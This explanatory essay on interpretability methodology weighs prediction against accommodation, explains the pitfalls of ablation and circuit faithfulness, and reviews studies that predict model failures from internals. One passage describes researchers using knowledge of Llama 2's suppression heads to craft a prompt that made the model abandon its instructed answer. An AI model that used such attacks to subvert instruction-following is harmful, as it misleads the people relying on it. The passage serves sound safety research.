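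Douglas and Magnus think prediction is especially useful for judging whether a theory has been fudged, because no formula like Akaike's measures the amount of fudging. Successful predictions can also show that a change to a theory was justified. For example, argon did not fit into Mendeleev's periodic table, and chemists suggested adding a column for it. The new column would have looked like a fudge if successful predictions of neon and other noble gases had not soon followed.

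The same standard could apply to the forecast about footballers. If Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to name papers by footballers, researchers might save the explanation by adding a second mechanism that recognises professions unlikely to publish. They could do this without risking a wrong prediction. The addition would deserve credit only if they used it to forecast something else, such as that the model would also decline to name papers by famous racing drivers.

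### Does the origin of a theory matter?

One objection is that evidence supports a theory through the logical relation between them, which cannot depend on which came first. John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that scientists who propose a theory before seeing the results usually have some other reason to believe it, and that this reason accounts for the theory's apparent advantage.

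Colin Howson put the point in terms of probability. Suppose one theory predicts a result outright, and a rival can fit it only by setting a free parameter to a particular value. If the two theories are equally probable at first, the rival with its parameter set is less probable than either, because it adds a claim that might be false. It can therefore remain less probable than the first theory after the result is known, even though both fit it. The difference comes from their starting probabilities, not from the act of prediction.

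This reply seriously weakens strong predictivism. Like the desk example, it also defeats the older claim that data used to build a theory can never support it. It barely weakens the argument from overfitting, since Hitchcock and Sober already agree that prediction has no further value once we can compare the theories themselves. Lipton can also accept most of it, because his argument assumes that scientists often can't see how coherent a theory is, and someone who could see this perfectly would not need to ask what the theory had predicted. The reply does conflict with Mayo's argument, which requires that the way researchers chose a hypothesis can change what the data show about it.

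Another reply is that the advantage comes from how researchers selected the evidence. Suppose forecasters test their explanation of why a model invents papers on ten obscure scientists, whom the model would probably get wrong whether or not the explanation is right. Another group has the model's answers about 1,000 people picked at random, collected before anyone had proposed the explanation. If the explanation fits those answers without adjustment, that is much better evidence than success on the ten scientists. A forecast on badly chosen cases may hardly test an explanation, which undermines an assumption many defenders of prediction make, that a predicted result is a harder test than a known one.

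The historical evidence is not decisive. Achinstein (1994), in *Explanation v. Prediction*, describes a challenge from the historian Stephen Brush, who found that scientists generally do not treat a theory's new predictions as better evidence than known facts it explains. Brush later made an exception for Mendeleev, whose predictions he thought did help the periodic table win acceptance, but Eric Scerri and John Worrall dispute this. In many famous cases, as Douglas and Magnus note, a theory predicted some striking results and also explained many old ones, so it is hard to tell which persuaded people. Scientists have also sometimes been persuaded by things that should not have persuaded them.

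A third criticism is that successful prediction may not fix the faults of accommodation, because a badly built theory can still predict well on the cases someone happens to test. A chemist who had burned one piece of metal could have used negative-weight phlogiston to predict correctly that the next piece would also gain weight, but the theory would be as fudged as before. This weakens the premise that only a sound theory is likely to pass. An overfitted explanation can also pass when the new inputs share the quirk that misled the researchers, for instance because they come from the same template.

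A successful forecast can also be one selected from many attempts. In a thought experiment by Patrick Maher, somebody correctly predicts 99 coin tosses in advance. Luck would achieve this once in 2⁹⁹ attempts, so we conclude that the person has a reliable method. Eric Barnes replied that if a large enough community were predicting tosses, the successful person would look more like a lottery winner. The same problem arises when researchers register a hundred forecasts and publicise only the five that succeed. Rubin (2025) lists such selective reporting among the practices that lower the severity of a test. Publishing every forecast, including the failures, protects against this.

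Dellsén argues that prediction can also introduce bias, because people who have announced a prediction have a motive to distort the results, perhaps without realising it. People who have no hypothesis yet lack this motive, since they can choose one that fits. He considers this compatible with weak predictivism because prediction and later fitting may each have their own advantage. Somebody other than the forecaster should therefore judge the outcomes, especially when identifying a failure requires interpretation, as it often does with misaligned answers.

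### Choosing one feature from 100,000

Suppose researchers have an explanation that implies a model will fail on inputs with a certain feature. They use it to choose ten inputs in advance that they expect the model to get wrong. If the explanation is right, the model fails on each input with probability 0.8. If it is wrong, the feature is irrelevant and the model fails on each with probability 0.2, its usual rate. When the researchers test the model, it fails on eight of the ten.

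A failure is four times as likely if the explanation is right as if it is wrong, and a correct answer is a quarter as likely. The likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the result favours the explanation, is therefore

4⁸ × (1/4)² = 4⁶ = 4,096.

A sceptic who had given the explanation a 1 per cent chance should now give it about 98 per cent. Multiplying the ratios assumes that the inputs fail independently, whether the explanation is right or wrong. If the ten inputs were rewordings of one question and always failed together, ten failures would count as one, and the ratio would be 4.

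Now suppose that the researchers had no explanation in advance. They took 100,000 features, each of which flags ten inputs, checked which inputs had failed, and picked a feature with eight failures. The probability that an irrelevant feature reaches eight or more is

45 × 0.2⁸ × 0.8² + 10 × 0.2⁹ × 0.8 + 0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.000078.

A probability of 0.000078 is tiny for one feature, but among 100,000 features the researchers should expect about eight to look this good (100,000 × 0.000078 = 7.8), even if none has anything to do with failure. The expected number rises to about 164 in a dictionary of 2.1 million features, the size that Wang and colleagues searched for the causes of emergent misalignment.

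| Failures among ten flagged inputs | Probability for one irrelevant feature | Expected number in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 0.000078 | 7.8 |
| 9 or more | 0.0000042 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.0000001 | 0.01 |

The expected numbers are correct even if the features overlap. If the features are independent, the probability that at least one irrelevant feature reaches eight is 99.96 per cent. Real features often flag some of the same inputs, so their chance successes tend to occur together and the exact probability is hard to calculate. Mayo quotes the sociologist Hanan Selvin making this point about tests on a single human population.

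One remedy is to correct for the search, though this requires more data. The Bonferroni correction multiplies the probability for the chosen feature by the number of features searched, and it remains valid when features overlap. After this correction, eight failures are no evidence at all, and nine fall well short of the usual 5 per cent standard. Ten out of ten would meet the standard, with a corrected probability of 1 per cent. But a feature that really marks failures would reach ten only 11 per cent of the time, so ten inputs are too few for a search of this size. With twenty inputs for each feature, fifteen failures would be enough, and a genuine feature would reach that total about 80 per cent of the time.

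Keynes and Howson would say that the evidence is equally strong for the forecast and the later fit, but that the feature found by searching was much less plausible to begin with. Suppose exactly one of the 100,000 features is the right one and nobody has any idea which. The odds against any particular feature are then 99,999 to 1. A score of eight out of ten has a likelihood ratio of 4,096, as it did for the forecast, but this only reduces the odds to about 24 to 1 against, a probability of 4 per cent. Mayo would say instead that the search made the test less severe. On either view, the researchers should not report the feature as though it had been the only candidate.

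The other remedy is to test the feature on fresh data. The researchers use it to choose ten new inputs that they predict will fail, and commit to the list before testing them. If eight of those fail, the ratio of 4,096 applies again, and the probability rises from 4 per cent to over 99 per cent. They could also run this test on all eight or so of the features that looked good. The chance that at least one irrelevant feature among them would again match eight or more failures is at most about 0.0006. The original search does not weaken the new evidence, because the researchers used it only to find candidates.

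These figures compare the explanation only with the alternative that the feature is irrelevant. They do not show that the forecast beats a baseline, such as a person guessing from the names alone. They also do not show that the feature causes the failures, which would require interventions to test.

### When prediction adds weight

A forecast adds the most evidence when outsiders cannot tell how much searching and adjustment went into an explanation. This is often the case in interpretability, where a published circuit rarely comes with a full list of the layers, thresholds and prompts that researchers tried, and it is unclear how to count the circuit's adjustable parts. A forecast makes that history matter much less, because researchers could not have fitted the explanation to an outcome that nobody had seen. This holds only if they publish all their forecasts and the predicted failures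 would be unlikely if the explanation were false.

If researchers disclose the whole search and correct for it properly, the same result is about equally strong evidence whether it came before or after the explanation. Timing also matters little when they are estimating one quantity by a reliable method, as with the desk. A forecast adds almost nothing when every reasonable rival explanation predicts the same failures. An explanation that fits a large, representative set of old failures without adjustment can then be better supported than one that correctly predicted ten easy cases.

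## What ablation shows and what it leaves open

A feature can predict failures accurately without causing any of them. To find out whether it is a cause, researchers have to change it, through ablation or steering, and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, published an ablation experiment in 2026 on Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Its researchers gave the model a riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer is "Scar". When they removed a group of 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba". The probability of "Scar" fell to 0.24, whereas removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left it at 0.91. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, calls this a genuine causal experiment with an appropriate control.

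In an ablation experiment, researchers run the model twice on the same prompt and alter only one part between runs, so nothing else can explain a different answer. They can repeat the test with random parts to check whether any damage of that size would have had the same effect. Steering supports a similar claim, that adding a direction at a given strength is enough to produce a behaviour. To test a whole circuit, researchers can also ablate everything outside it and see whether the behaviour remains. They call the circuit faithful if its output stays close to the full model's.

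A successful ablation experiment therefore shows only that a part affects a behaviour on the inputs tested and with the replacement chosen.

### What the replacement removes

Yavuz tested Qwen3-0.6B on ten questions about capital cities, each with two options such as Paris and Stockholm. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's margin, the gap between its scores for the right and wrong options, by 27 per cent. Zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. On ten new questions, zeroing the same 12 neurons reduced the margin by 24 per cent. One possible explanation is that these neurons help the model recall capitals.

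But when Yavuz set the neurons to the values they take on other capital questions, the margin barely changed. Their activity was nearly constant, typically varying by 0.12 around a magnitude of 2.53. Setting the neurons to zero had removed a steady signal that the model depends on, and there was no evidence that this signal carried information about Paris.

The choice of replacement can even determine which parts belong to a circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, studied a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that reports what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One connection carries the position of each character. Positions are the same for every input, so replacing the connection's activity with values from another input has no effect. Setting it to zero destroys the position information, and the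 program fails. Both results are correct, but the connection counts as part of the circuit only when it is tested by zeroing.

The score for the most studied circuit in a language model also depends on the ablation method. Kevin Wang and colleagues found this circuit in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, in 2022. It performs indirect object identification, which means completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". When Wang and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit with average values, the circuit kept 87 per cent of the full model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. Miller and colleagues tried other reasonable methods, such as replacing individual connections instead of whole components, and got scores ranging from below zero to above 100 per cent.

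A looser test can also make a circuit look more accurate than it is. Many researchers keep every outgoing connection of a chosen component, including those outside the circuit. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that this raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the circuit's own connections.

### Several circuits can pass the same test

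Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They also found an average of 536 valid ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates. That makes about 45,500 explanations of one network, most of them incompatible with one another.

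Nobody can check every circuit in a language model, but Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a way to look for alternatives in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They searched GPT-2 for a circuit that identifies indirect objects, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's connections. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 connections and share 96. Each gets every test sentence right on its own, and removing either from the full model reduces accuracy to about 46 per cent, close to guessing. Both therefore pass the usual tests for sufficiency and necessity.

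*Certified Circuits* (2026) describes how replacing the examples used to find a circuit with equivalent examples of the same concept can produce a substantially different circuit.

But different circuits can implement the same mechanism. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, a family of open models built for research, as the models copied sequences of common or rare tokens. The circuits for common and rare tokens had different connections, but connections found with one group of tokens generally helped with the others too. In all but the smallest model, a shared core achieved at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. The researchers also trained small models that followed two different rules, and their tests detected the difference, so their failure to find one in the Pythia models is informative.

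If several circuits carry out the same computation, they imply the same behaviour on new inputs, so someone who only wants to predict that behaviour need hardly care which one a researcher finds. The difference is very important, however, to a developer who wants to disable a behaviour by removing connections.

### Compensation

Chen and colleagues reduced the circuits for indirect objects to three connections, which give the right answer 86.7 per cent of the time with the rest of the network switched off. They then removed these connections from the otherwise intact model.

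| Connections removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

A researcher who ablated the three connections one at a time would wrongly conclude that none of them matters, because the model still works when any one of them is removed.

Some backup parts become active only after damage. Kevin Wang and colleagues found attention heads in GPT-2 that do little until an ablation disables the heads that normally supply the name. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues observed that later components can take over from an ablated layer, and named this the Hydra effect. Chen and colleagues argue that their alternative circuits differ because they are active in normal operation. However, they tested each circuit with all other connections set to zero, which never happens in normal operation. The test shows that each circuit can do the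 task, but it is weaker evidence that the model ordinarily relies on both.

Yavuz found a similar redundancy in smaller versions of the *Lion King* experiment. He gave three small models two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the film's main character. He then replaced the activity of 12 neurons with their values from the first step alone (who is the main character?). In 28 of 32 cases, the model then ranked the intermediate answer, "Simba", above "Scar". He tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons, and in 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. Such redundancy could also undermine methods such as BLOCK-EM, which is meant to prevent emergent misalignment by blocking chosen features during fine-tuning.

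### Activations that never occur naturally

An intervention is informative only if the altered model still works in roughly the normal way. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) showed that several common methods push activations outside the range they occupy on real inputs. They note that Lindsey and colleagues multiplied features by as much as 15 in some experiments. Such shifts are often harmless because later layers ignore the unusual part, but they can also switch on a pathway that the model never normally uses.

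Grant and colleagues give a small worked example. A layer receives four numbers, and one of its three units computes

*u* = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *x*₃ − *x*₄).

The network assigns an input to class A if the three units add up to more than zero, and to class B otherwise. To change the output from B to A, a researcher adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Activations | *u* | Sum of the three units | Class |
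|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.25 | A |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | B |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | B |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) after the intervention | 0.5 | 0.5 | A |

The intervention works only because it activates *u*, which is inactive on every natural input. The researcher would wrongly conclude that the network normally recognises class A in this way. For the other B input, the same intervention works through a unit that the network does use to recognise class A, but the two cases can't be told apart from the network's output alone.

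To measure this danger in language models, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four of them. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so the models behaved as before. One task was to continue a sentence about a king or a queen with "he" or "she". Liu and Chen used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that swapping its value between two prompts changes the answer as intended. When they used pathways that pushed individual units outside their normal range, 81 to 100 per cent of the method's successes on this task depended mainly on the planted pathway.

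The results for unmodified models are more reassuring. At most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions of the standard types relied on units outside their normal range. But although the check caught 80 to 94 per cent of planted cases that involved such units, it caught at most 2.6 per cent of those in which every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal. The danger is greatest when researchers train an intervention to succeed, because the training rewards any way of reaching the right answer.

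### Good averages and bad cases

Suppose the full model scores the right name 4 points above the wrong one on one prompt and 1 point above it on another, while the circuit's margins are 3 points and 2 points. Dividing the circuit's total by the model's gives 5/5, or 100 per cent, although the circuit matches the model on neither prompt. Averaging the two prompts' percentages, 75 and 200, gives 137.5 per cent. Kevin Wang and colleagues used the first calculation. Miller and colleagues found that the second gave substantially higher scores, and that the indirect-object circuit matched GPT-2 on average but not on many individual prompts.

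In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) went looking for the worst cases. They tested three published circuits: the one for indirect objects, one that completes a range of years with a later year, and one that names the next parameter in a docstring (the description at the top of a Python function). For each circuit they took a million pairs of prompts. The model and the circuit both processed the first prompt of each pair, and the second supplied replacement values for everything outside the circuit. The researchers then compared the two sets of word probabilities by their KL divergence,

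*D* = the sum over all words *w* of *p*(*w*) × ln(*p*(*w*)/*q*(*w*)),

where *p* comes from the full model and *q* from the circuit. A value of zero is a perfect match. If the model were certain of one word, a divergence of 0.59 would mean that the circuit gave that word a probability of 55 per cent. A divergence of 8.83 would mean about 0.015 per cent.

When they paired the prompts as the circuits' discoverers had, the results were as follows.

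| Circuit | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstrings | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Later years | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The failures occur on ordinary sentences. In one of the worst, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house and Jacob gives a necklace to somebody. GPT-2 correctly predicts "Stephen", but the circuit predicts "Jacob" with high confidence. A kiss, necklace or ring appears in eight of the ten worst cases listed for this circuit, although these are only three of the eight objects in the dataset. The researchers suspect that something outside the circuit becomes active in romantic contexts. They noticed the pattern after seeing the results, so it still needs to be tested on new sentences.

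Such extreme failures are rare, as the 99th percentiles show, and the circuit that handles years did well throughout. An explanation that is right in most cases is good enough for many purposes, but it is less useful for predicting failures, which may occur mostly on the few inputs where the circuit and the model differ.

The main analysis by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso was harsher. They paired prompts freely, so the second might mention a different place and object. They justified this from the explanation, in which the circuit finds the right name without using the place or the object. Changing these should therefore make little difference, yet the mean divergence for indirect objects rose from 0.59 to 5.15. This amounts to a failed prediction, though the test was perhaps not completely fair, because the divergence covers every possible next word, while the discoverers' headline score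 measured only the choice between two names.

### "Doctor" or "male"

In the translation example from Lee and colleagues, the ablation works perfectly but doesn't settle what the neuron that causes the masculine article represents. In the model's training data, all the men and only the men are doctors, so the neuron might represent "doctor" or "male". Two more complicated readings also fit the data.

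| Person in the sentence | "doctor" | "male" | "doctor or male" | "doctor and male" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, doctor | on | on | on | on |
| Woman, other job | off | off | off | off |
| Woman, doctor | on | off | on | off |
| Man, other job | off | on | on | off |

The training data contains only the cases in the first two rows. For a male doctor, the neuron is on under every reading, so switching it off removes the masculine article. For a woman with another job, the neuron is already off, so switching it off does nothing. Since every reading predicts these results, repeating the ablation on more sentences of these two kinds would not show which reading is right.

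A sentence about a female doctor separates "doctor" from "male", but not from "doctor or male". Separating "doctor" from "doctor or male" requires a sentence about a man with another job, such as a nurse. Together, the two new sentences separate all four readings, because each reading has a different on/off pattern in the last two rows.

### Is prediction stronger evidence than ablation?

Lee and colleagues call prediction "the strongest form of evaluation". The translation example suggests an argument for this with four premises.

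1. A mechanistic explanation has consequences for inputs that researchers have not yet tried.
2. Rival explanations can agree about every ablation on the original inputs.
3. The rivals disagree about some new inputs, and researchers can find these.
4. Nobody can adjust an explanation to fit an outcome that nobody has seen.

If all four are true, a forecast can eliminate rivals that ablation cannot.

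The first premise depends on how far an explanation is meant to apply. "Removing these neurons changes the answer to this riddle" implies nothing about other riddles. Yavuz's groups of neurons worked almost equally well on rewordings of the same question, but on different two-step questions they typically moved the model only 9 to 18 per cent of the way towards changing its preferred answer. Labelling them as general neurons for two-step reasoning would have led to a bad forecast. Researchers have reported a similar weakness in "hallucination neurons", which pass intervention tests but transfer poorly.

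The XOR network and the translation model both support the second premise. But in the translation model, the rival explanations all include the claim that the neuron causes the masculine article. Ablation has already ruled out a different explanation, that the neuron is merely active at the same time as the real cause.

The third premise is sometimes false. All 85 XOR circuits give the right answer to every possible input, so no forecast of the network's output could separate them. Méloux and colleagues compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same results. New inputs also don't help if the rival explanations predict the same results for them. Before testing his ten new capital questions, Yavuz could have correctly forecast that setting the 12 neurons to zero would reduce the margin. That would not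 have been evidence that the neurons store capitals, because removing a constant signal has the same effect. He needed to replace the neurons' values with something other than zero to tell the two explanations apart.

The fourth premise is true but doesn't favour prediction over ablation. Researchers can also forecast the result of an ablation before they run it.

The argument also leaves out that a neuron can reliably predict a model's output without being part of the mechanism that produces it. Suppose another neuron in the translation model is active whenever a sentence mentions a hospital. Most people in hospital sentences are doctors, so the neuron's activity accurately predicts the masculine article, even in sentences that nobody has tested. But switching the neuron off doesn't change the article, because the model doesn't use it to choose one.

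Forecasting what happens on well-chosen new inputs gives better evidence than ablation about what a part represents and how widely an explanation applies, but ablation gives better evidence that the part is a cause.

### Forecasting an ablation

Researchers can get both kinds of evidence by predicting what an ablation will do on a new kind of input. For example, they might have three hypotheses about a neuron in the translation model. The neuron may represent "doctor" and cause the masculine article, or it may represent "male" and cause the masculine article. It may also be active for doctors without causing the article, which another part of the model produces.

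| Hypothesis | Switch it off for a male doctor | Article for a female doctor | Switch it off for a female doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause, "doctor" | article changes | masculine | article changes |
| Cause, "male" | article changes | feminine | no change |
| Not a cause, active for doctors | no change | masculine | no change |

The ordinary ablation in the second column rules out only the last hypothesis, and the forecast in the third column rules out only the middle one. The ablation on a new kind of sentence, in the last column, rules out both and leaves only the first. It is also the riskiest prediction, since two of the three hypotheses imply that it will fail.

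If the article did not change, the result would be harder to interpret than if it did, because the neuron might not be a cause or another part of the model might have compensated. Researchers should therefore record whether the neuron was active and which article the model used before the ablation. They should also replace the neuron's activity with a value from a real sentence, because setting it to zero might remove a constant signal or create a state that never occurs naturally. Treating a random neuron the same way provides a control.

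Researchers could test the explanation of the Karpathy answer in the same way. They would predict that Claude 3.5 Haiku will invent papers for most of the footballers on a list, and that its "known answer" features will be active for their names. They would also predict that the model will decline to answer once these features are set to their values for an unfamiliar name. Lindsey and colleagues have shown something like this last step for Karpathy by strongly suppressing the features. If the model invented papers for the footballers and kept doing so after the intervention, the features could still serve as a warning sign, but the claim that they cause the failure would be in doubt until researchers had ruled out compensation.

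## Predicting failing inputs from a model's internal structure

The footballer test is hypothetical, but since 2023 researchers have tried several times to predict from a model's internals which inputs it will get wrong. Most of these attempts involve tasks much simpler than recalling somebody's papers, such as matching brackets or adding two numbers. Some of the best scores also come from methods that must run the model on an input before assessing it, so they detect failures rather than predict them.

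### A failure that did not happen

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang and colleagues describe the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small and say that a simple three-step algorithm is enough for the task: find all the names so far, remove any that occur more than once, and output the one that remains. In the sentence about John buying flowers, "John" occurs twice, so the algorithm outputs "Mary".

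This algorithm gets every ordinary sentence of this kind right, but *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), an audit of GPT-2 small's errors on the task, found that the model was 79.7 per cent accurate. The algorithm alone therefore can't predict which sentences the model gets wrong.

The algorithm does imply failure on a different kind of sentence, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary was tired, and John gave a drink to". Both names occur twice, so removing repeated names leaves no name to output. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Nainani and colleagues tested prompts that repeat the indirect object in this way, which they call DoubleIO and TripleIO. They reported that the circuit generalised better than researchers had thought. Its attention heads kept their functions, and it needed only small changes such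 as extra input connections.

They call the unexpected behaviour "S2 Hacking", after the usual label for the second mention of the subject ("John"). The original description of the circuit suggests a possible mechanism. One group of heads detects a repetition at S2, and another then turns attention away from the two places where the subject's name appears. If the heads act only there, they will suppress "John" and leave both mentions of "Mary" alone. The forecast was wrong because the three-step summary was less precise than the circuit. Someone reasoning from the summary would have predicted a failure, but the heads and their positions might have led them to predict success.

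### The California example

In an earlier study, *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) used a mechanism to find a failure that did happen. They examined how Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta, obeys an instruction not to use a particular word. They asked for one-word answers to prompts such as "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of". When they forbade "California", the smallest chat model had to suppress the true answer, and 35 of its 1,057 components were enough to account for the suppression.

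One of the suppressing heads attends to "California" even when some other word is forbidden. To exploit this, the researchers added two words to the instructions, which then described "an obedient assistant from California". The forbidden word was "floor", so the model should still have answered "California". But the probability of that answer fell from 96.3 to 17.7 per cent, and the model's top answer became "San Francisco". When the researchers restored the normal activity of the strongest suppressing head, "California" returned to the top with a probability of 37.3 per cent, so that head explains part of the failure.

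Tony Wang and colleagues took the example as a sign that the model relies on messy heuristics, perhaps too complicated for anyone to describe in full. A critic replied online that it showed the opposite, since the researchers had used their analysis of the heads to find the failing prompt and predict the result. One of the researchers agreed that the analysis had led them to the prompt, but he said the trick is finicky and doubted that even a hundred pages would be enough to describe when it works.

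The critic has the better case on prediction. The researchers used the model's internals to choose an input on which it should fail, and it failed. This is closer to the footballer test than most later work. But it is weak evidence, because they called it their first clean attack and didn't report how many prompts hadn't worked. They also didn't estimate how often such prompts succeed. If they had predicted that, say, a third of such insertions would cause an error, the results could have clearly shown them to be wrong. Similar attacks worked on the 13-billion-parameter model, but they found none for the 70-billion-parameter one, which was also much harder for them to study.

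*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* cites a newer example of the same approach. In 2026, Gurnee and colleagues inspected a model's attention patterns in a counting task, proposed a specific way the model could fail, and built a "visual illusion" to test whether it did.

### Which rule will a model follow?

In that paper's main experiment, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained 270 very small transformers to label strings of brackets true or false. Under a counting rule, a string is true if it has as many opening as closing brackets. Under a nesting rule, the brackets must also pair up in order, so that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones as the string is read from left to right.

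| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Kind seen in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | true | true | yes |
| `(()))` | false | false | yes |
| `())(` | true | false | no |

Every model reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on familiar kinds of strings, so an ordinary test set could not show which rule it had learned. On strings like the last one, the models ranged from always answering "true" to always answering "false".

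Li and colleagues used only familiar strings to look for attention heads that separate the positions with too many closing brackets from all the others. They predicted that a model with such a head would follow the nesting rule on new strings. Among models with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with such a head mostly followed the rule. The heads were present in 68 per cent of the models that followed the rule. In a separate test, they fitted predictors to some models and scored those predictors on other models by AUROC.

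| Predictor | Held-out models, known training settings | Held-out training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of such a head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and regularisation only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Knowing how similar models had turned out gave better predictions than examining a model's internals. The internals helped only when the training settings were new. Even then, general statistics such as the largest attention weight predicted failures as well as the heads that track nesting did. The experiment therefore supports the claim that attention contains a useful signal more strongly than the claim that finding this signal requires the researchers' interpretation of the heads.

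Eighteen one-layer models also labelled new strings "true" whenever the first symbol was an opening bracket, which neither rule implies. A forecast that only chooses between the two rules would miss this behaviour. The models can't have relied on this shortcut for familiar strings, because it gets half of the false ones wrong.

The ablation results disagree with the forecast in one respect. Some heads always attend to the positions that break the nesting rule. Others, which Li and colleagues call sign-matching heads, attend to them only when the whole string ends with too many closing brackets. The researchers replaced the attention in every head with equal attention to all earlier positions. The models then followed the nesting rule less where heads of the first type were active on the new strings, as expected, but more where sign-matching heads were active. So the presence of sign-matching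 heads suggests that a model will follow the nesting rule, even though the heads themselves make it follow the rule less.

This conflict appears only when heads are classified by their behaviour on the new strings. The forecast used their behaviour on familiar strings, and a quarter of the sign-matching heads behaved differently on the new ones. When Li and colleagues grouped heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, ablating either type tended to weaken the nesting rule, as forecast. Ablation reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 per cent on average, so testing only those strings would have given little sign that the heads mattered.

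A second experiment used 79 language models of about 19 million parameters that turn statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model that follows the sentence's structure should move "does" to the front, while one that moves the first auxiliary verb will begin with "Doesn't". Fifty-nine models had a head that attends to the main verb's auxiliary, and 76 per cent of these models mostly used the structural rule. But the published figures imply that 53 of all 79 models did, so predicting the structural rule for every model would have been right 67 per cent of the time. Ablating the heads changed the results by less than one percentage point, and there is no evidence that they cause the behaviour.

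In both experiments, the predictor uses no activations from the new inputs, a stricter condition than a run-time detector has to meet. But Li and colleagues designed the difficult inputs themselves, so their method predicts which models will fail on a known class of input but doesn't identify the class itself.

### Checking for the usual mechanism

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, start from the idea that when a model solves a task reliably, it uses one systematic method. If an unusual input prevents the model from using that method, its answer is more likely to be wrong.

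In the indirect-object task, the key variable is whether the answer is the first or the second name in the sentence. The researchers use distributed alignment search to find the activations that carry this variable in Llama-3-8B-Instruct on prompts that it answers correctly. For a new prompt, they copy those activations into a set of *k* old prompts. If the new prompt's answer is its first name, the model should now give the first name in each old prompt as well. The risk of error is high when this seldom happens, and the score is

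*f* = (number of old prompts on which the model gives the expected answer) / *k*.

They call this counterfactual simulation. Value probing, which takes less compute, trains a classifier to read the variable directly and treats an uncertain reading as a sign that the model may fail. The baselines are the model's confidence in its answer and ordinary probes trained on examples of right and wrong answers. Huang and colleagues tested these methods on five tasks, each with two changes that made the prompts harder without changing the problem. The table gives AUROC for one change to each task, using the best version of each method.

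| Change to the prompt | Model's accuracy | Counterfactual simulation | Confidence | Probe on last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese names instead of American ones | 98% → 83% | 0.997 | 0.767 | 0.607 |
| A different currency in a question about a price range | 96% → 91% | 0.856 | 0.631 | 0.627 |
| Japanese text in a question about a city's country | 90% → 86% | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.808 |
| A distracting option in a multiple-choice question | 65% → 55% | 0.810 | 0.770 | 0.694 |
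| A longer passage from a book the model must not identify | 97% → 96% | 0.860 | 0.931 | 0.830 |

Counterfactual simulation came first in eight of the ten changed settings. Its advantage was much smaller on unchanged prompts, and the probe beat it on the price questions by 0.955 to 0.907. The probe had apparently learned cues that disappeared when the familiar currency was replaced. The researchers also tried a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on unchanged questions about cities, and counterfactual simulation scored 0.877 while confidence scored 0.649. In another set of tests, they varied the size of the shift by giving the model two example cities from a single country before the real question. With examples from Vietnam, the model was right 89 per cent of the time, and confidence and counterfactual simulation both had an AUROC of about 0.93. With examples from Suriname, the model's accuracy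 fell to 72 per cent and the AUROC for confidence fell to 0.74, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

These results are good evidence that a part's causal role helps identify signals that still predict errors after a shift. But a causal role is not sufficient, since some activations in earlier layers strongly affected the output but predicted errors poorly. The model probably computes these activations correctly even when its answer is wrong.

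The near-perfect score for Chinese names should be read with some caution. Huang and colleagues say that the expected position can come from either the prompt or the model's own answer. Working it out from the prompt means solving the problem, which is easy here but impossible when nobody knows the answer. The test sets also contain equal numbers of right and wrong answers. An alarm with the same AUROC would be much less useful for the book passages, where the model is wrong only 4 per cent of the time.

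The larger limitation is that the method has to run the model on the new prompt, and then again on each old one. It works well as a detector under distribution shift, but a developer can't use it to work out which prompts to write.

### Different circuits for similar problems

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, compares the circuits that a model uses for different versions of one task. For each version, Sun uses a fast approximation to estimate how much ablating each connection in the model would change performance, then ranks the connections by importance. Sun considers two versions' circuits similar if their rankings correlate closely.

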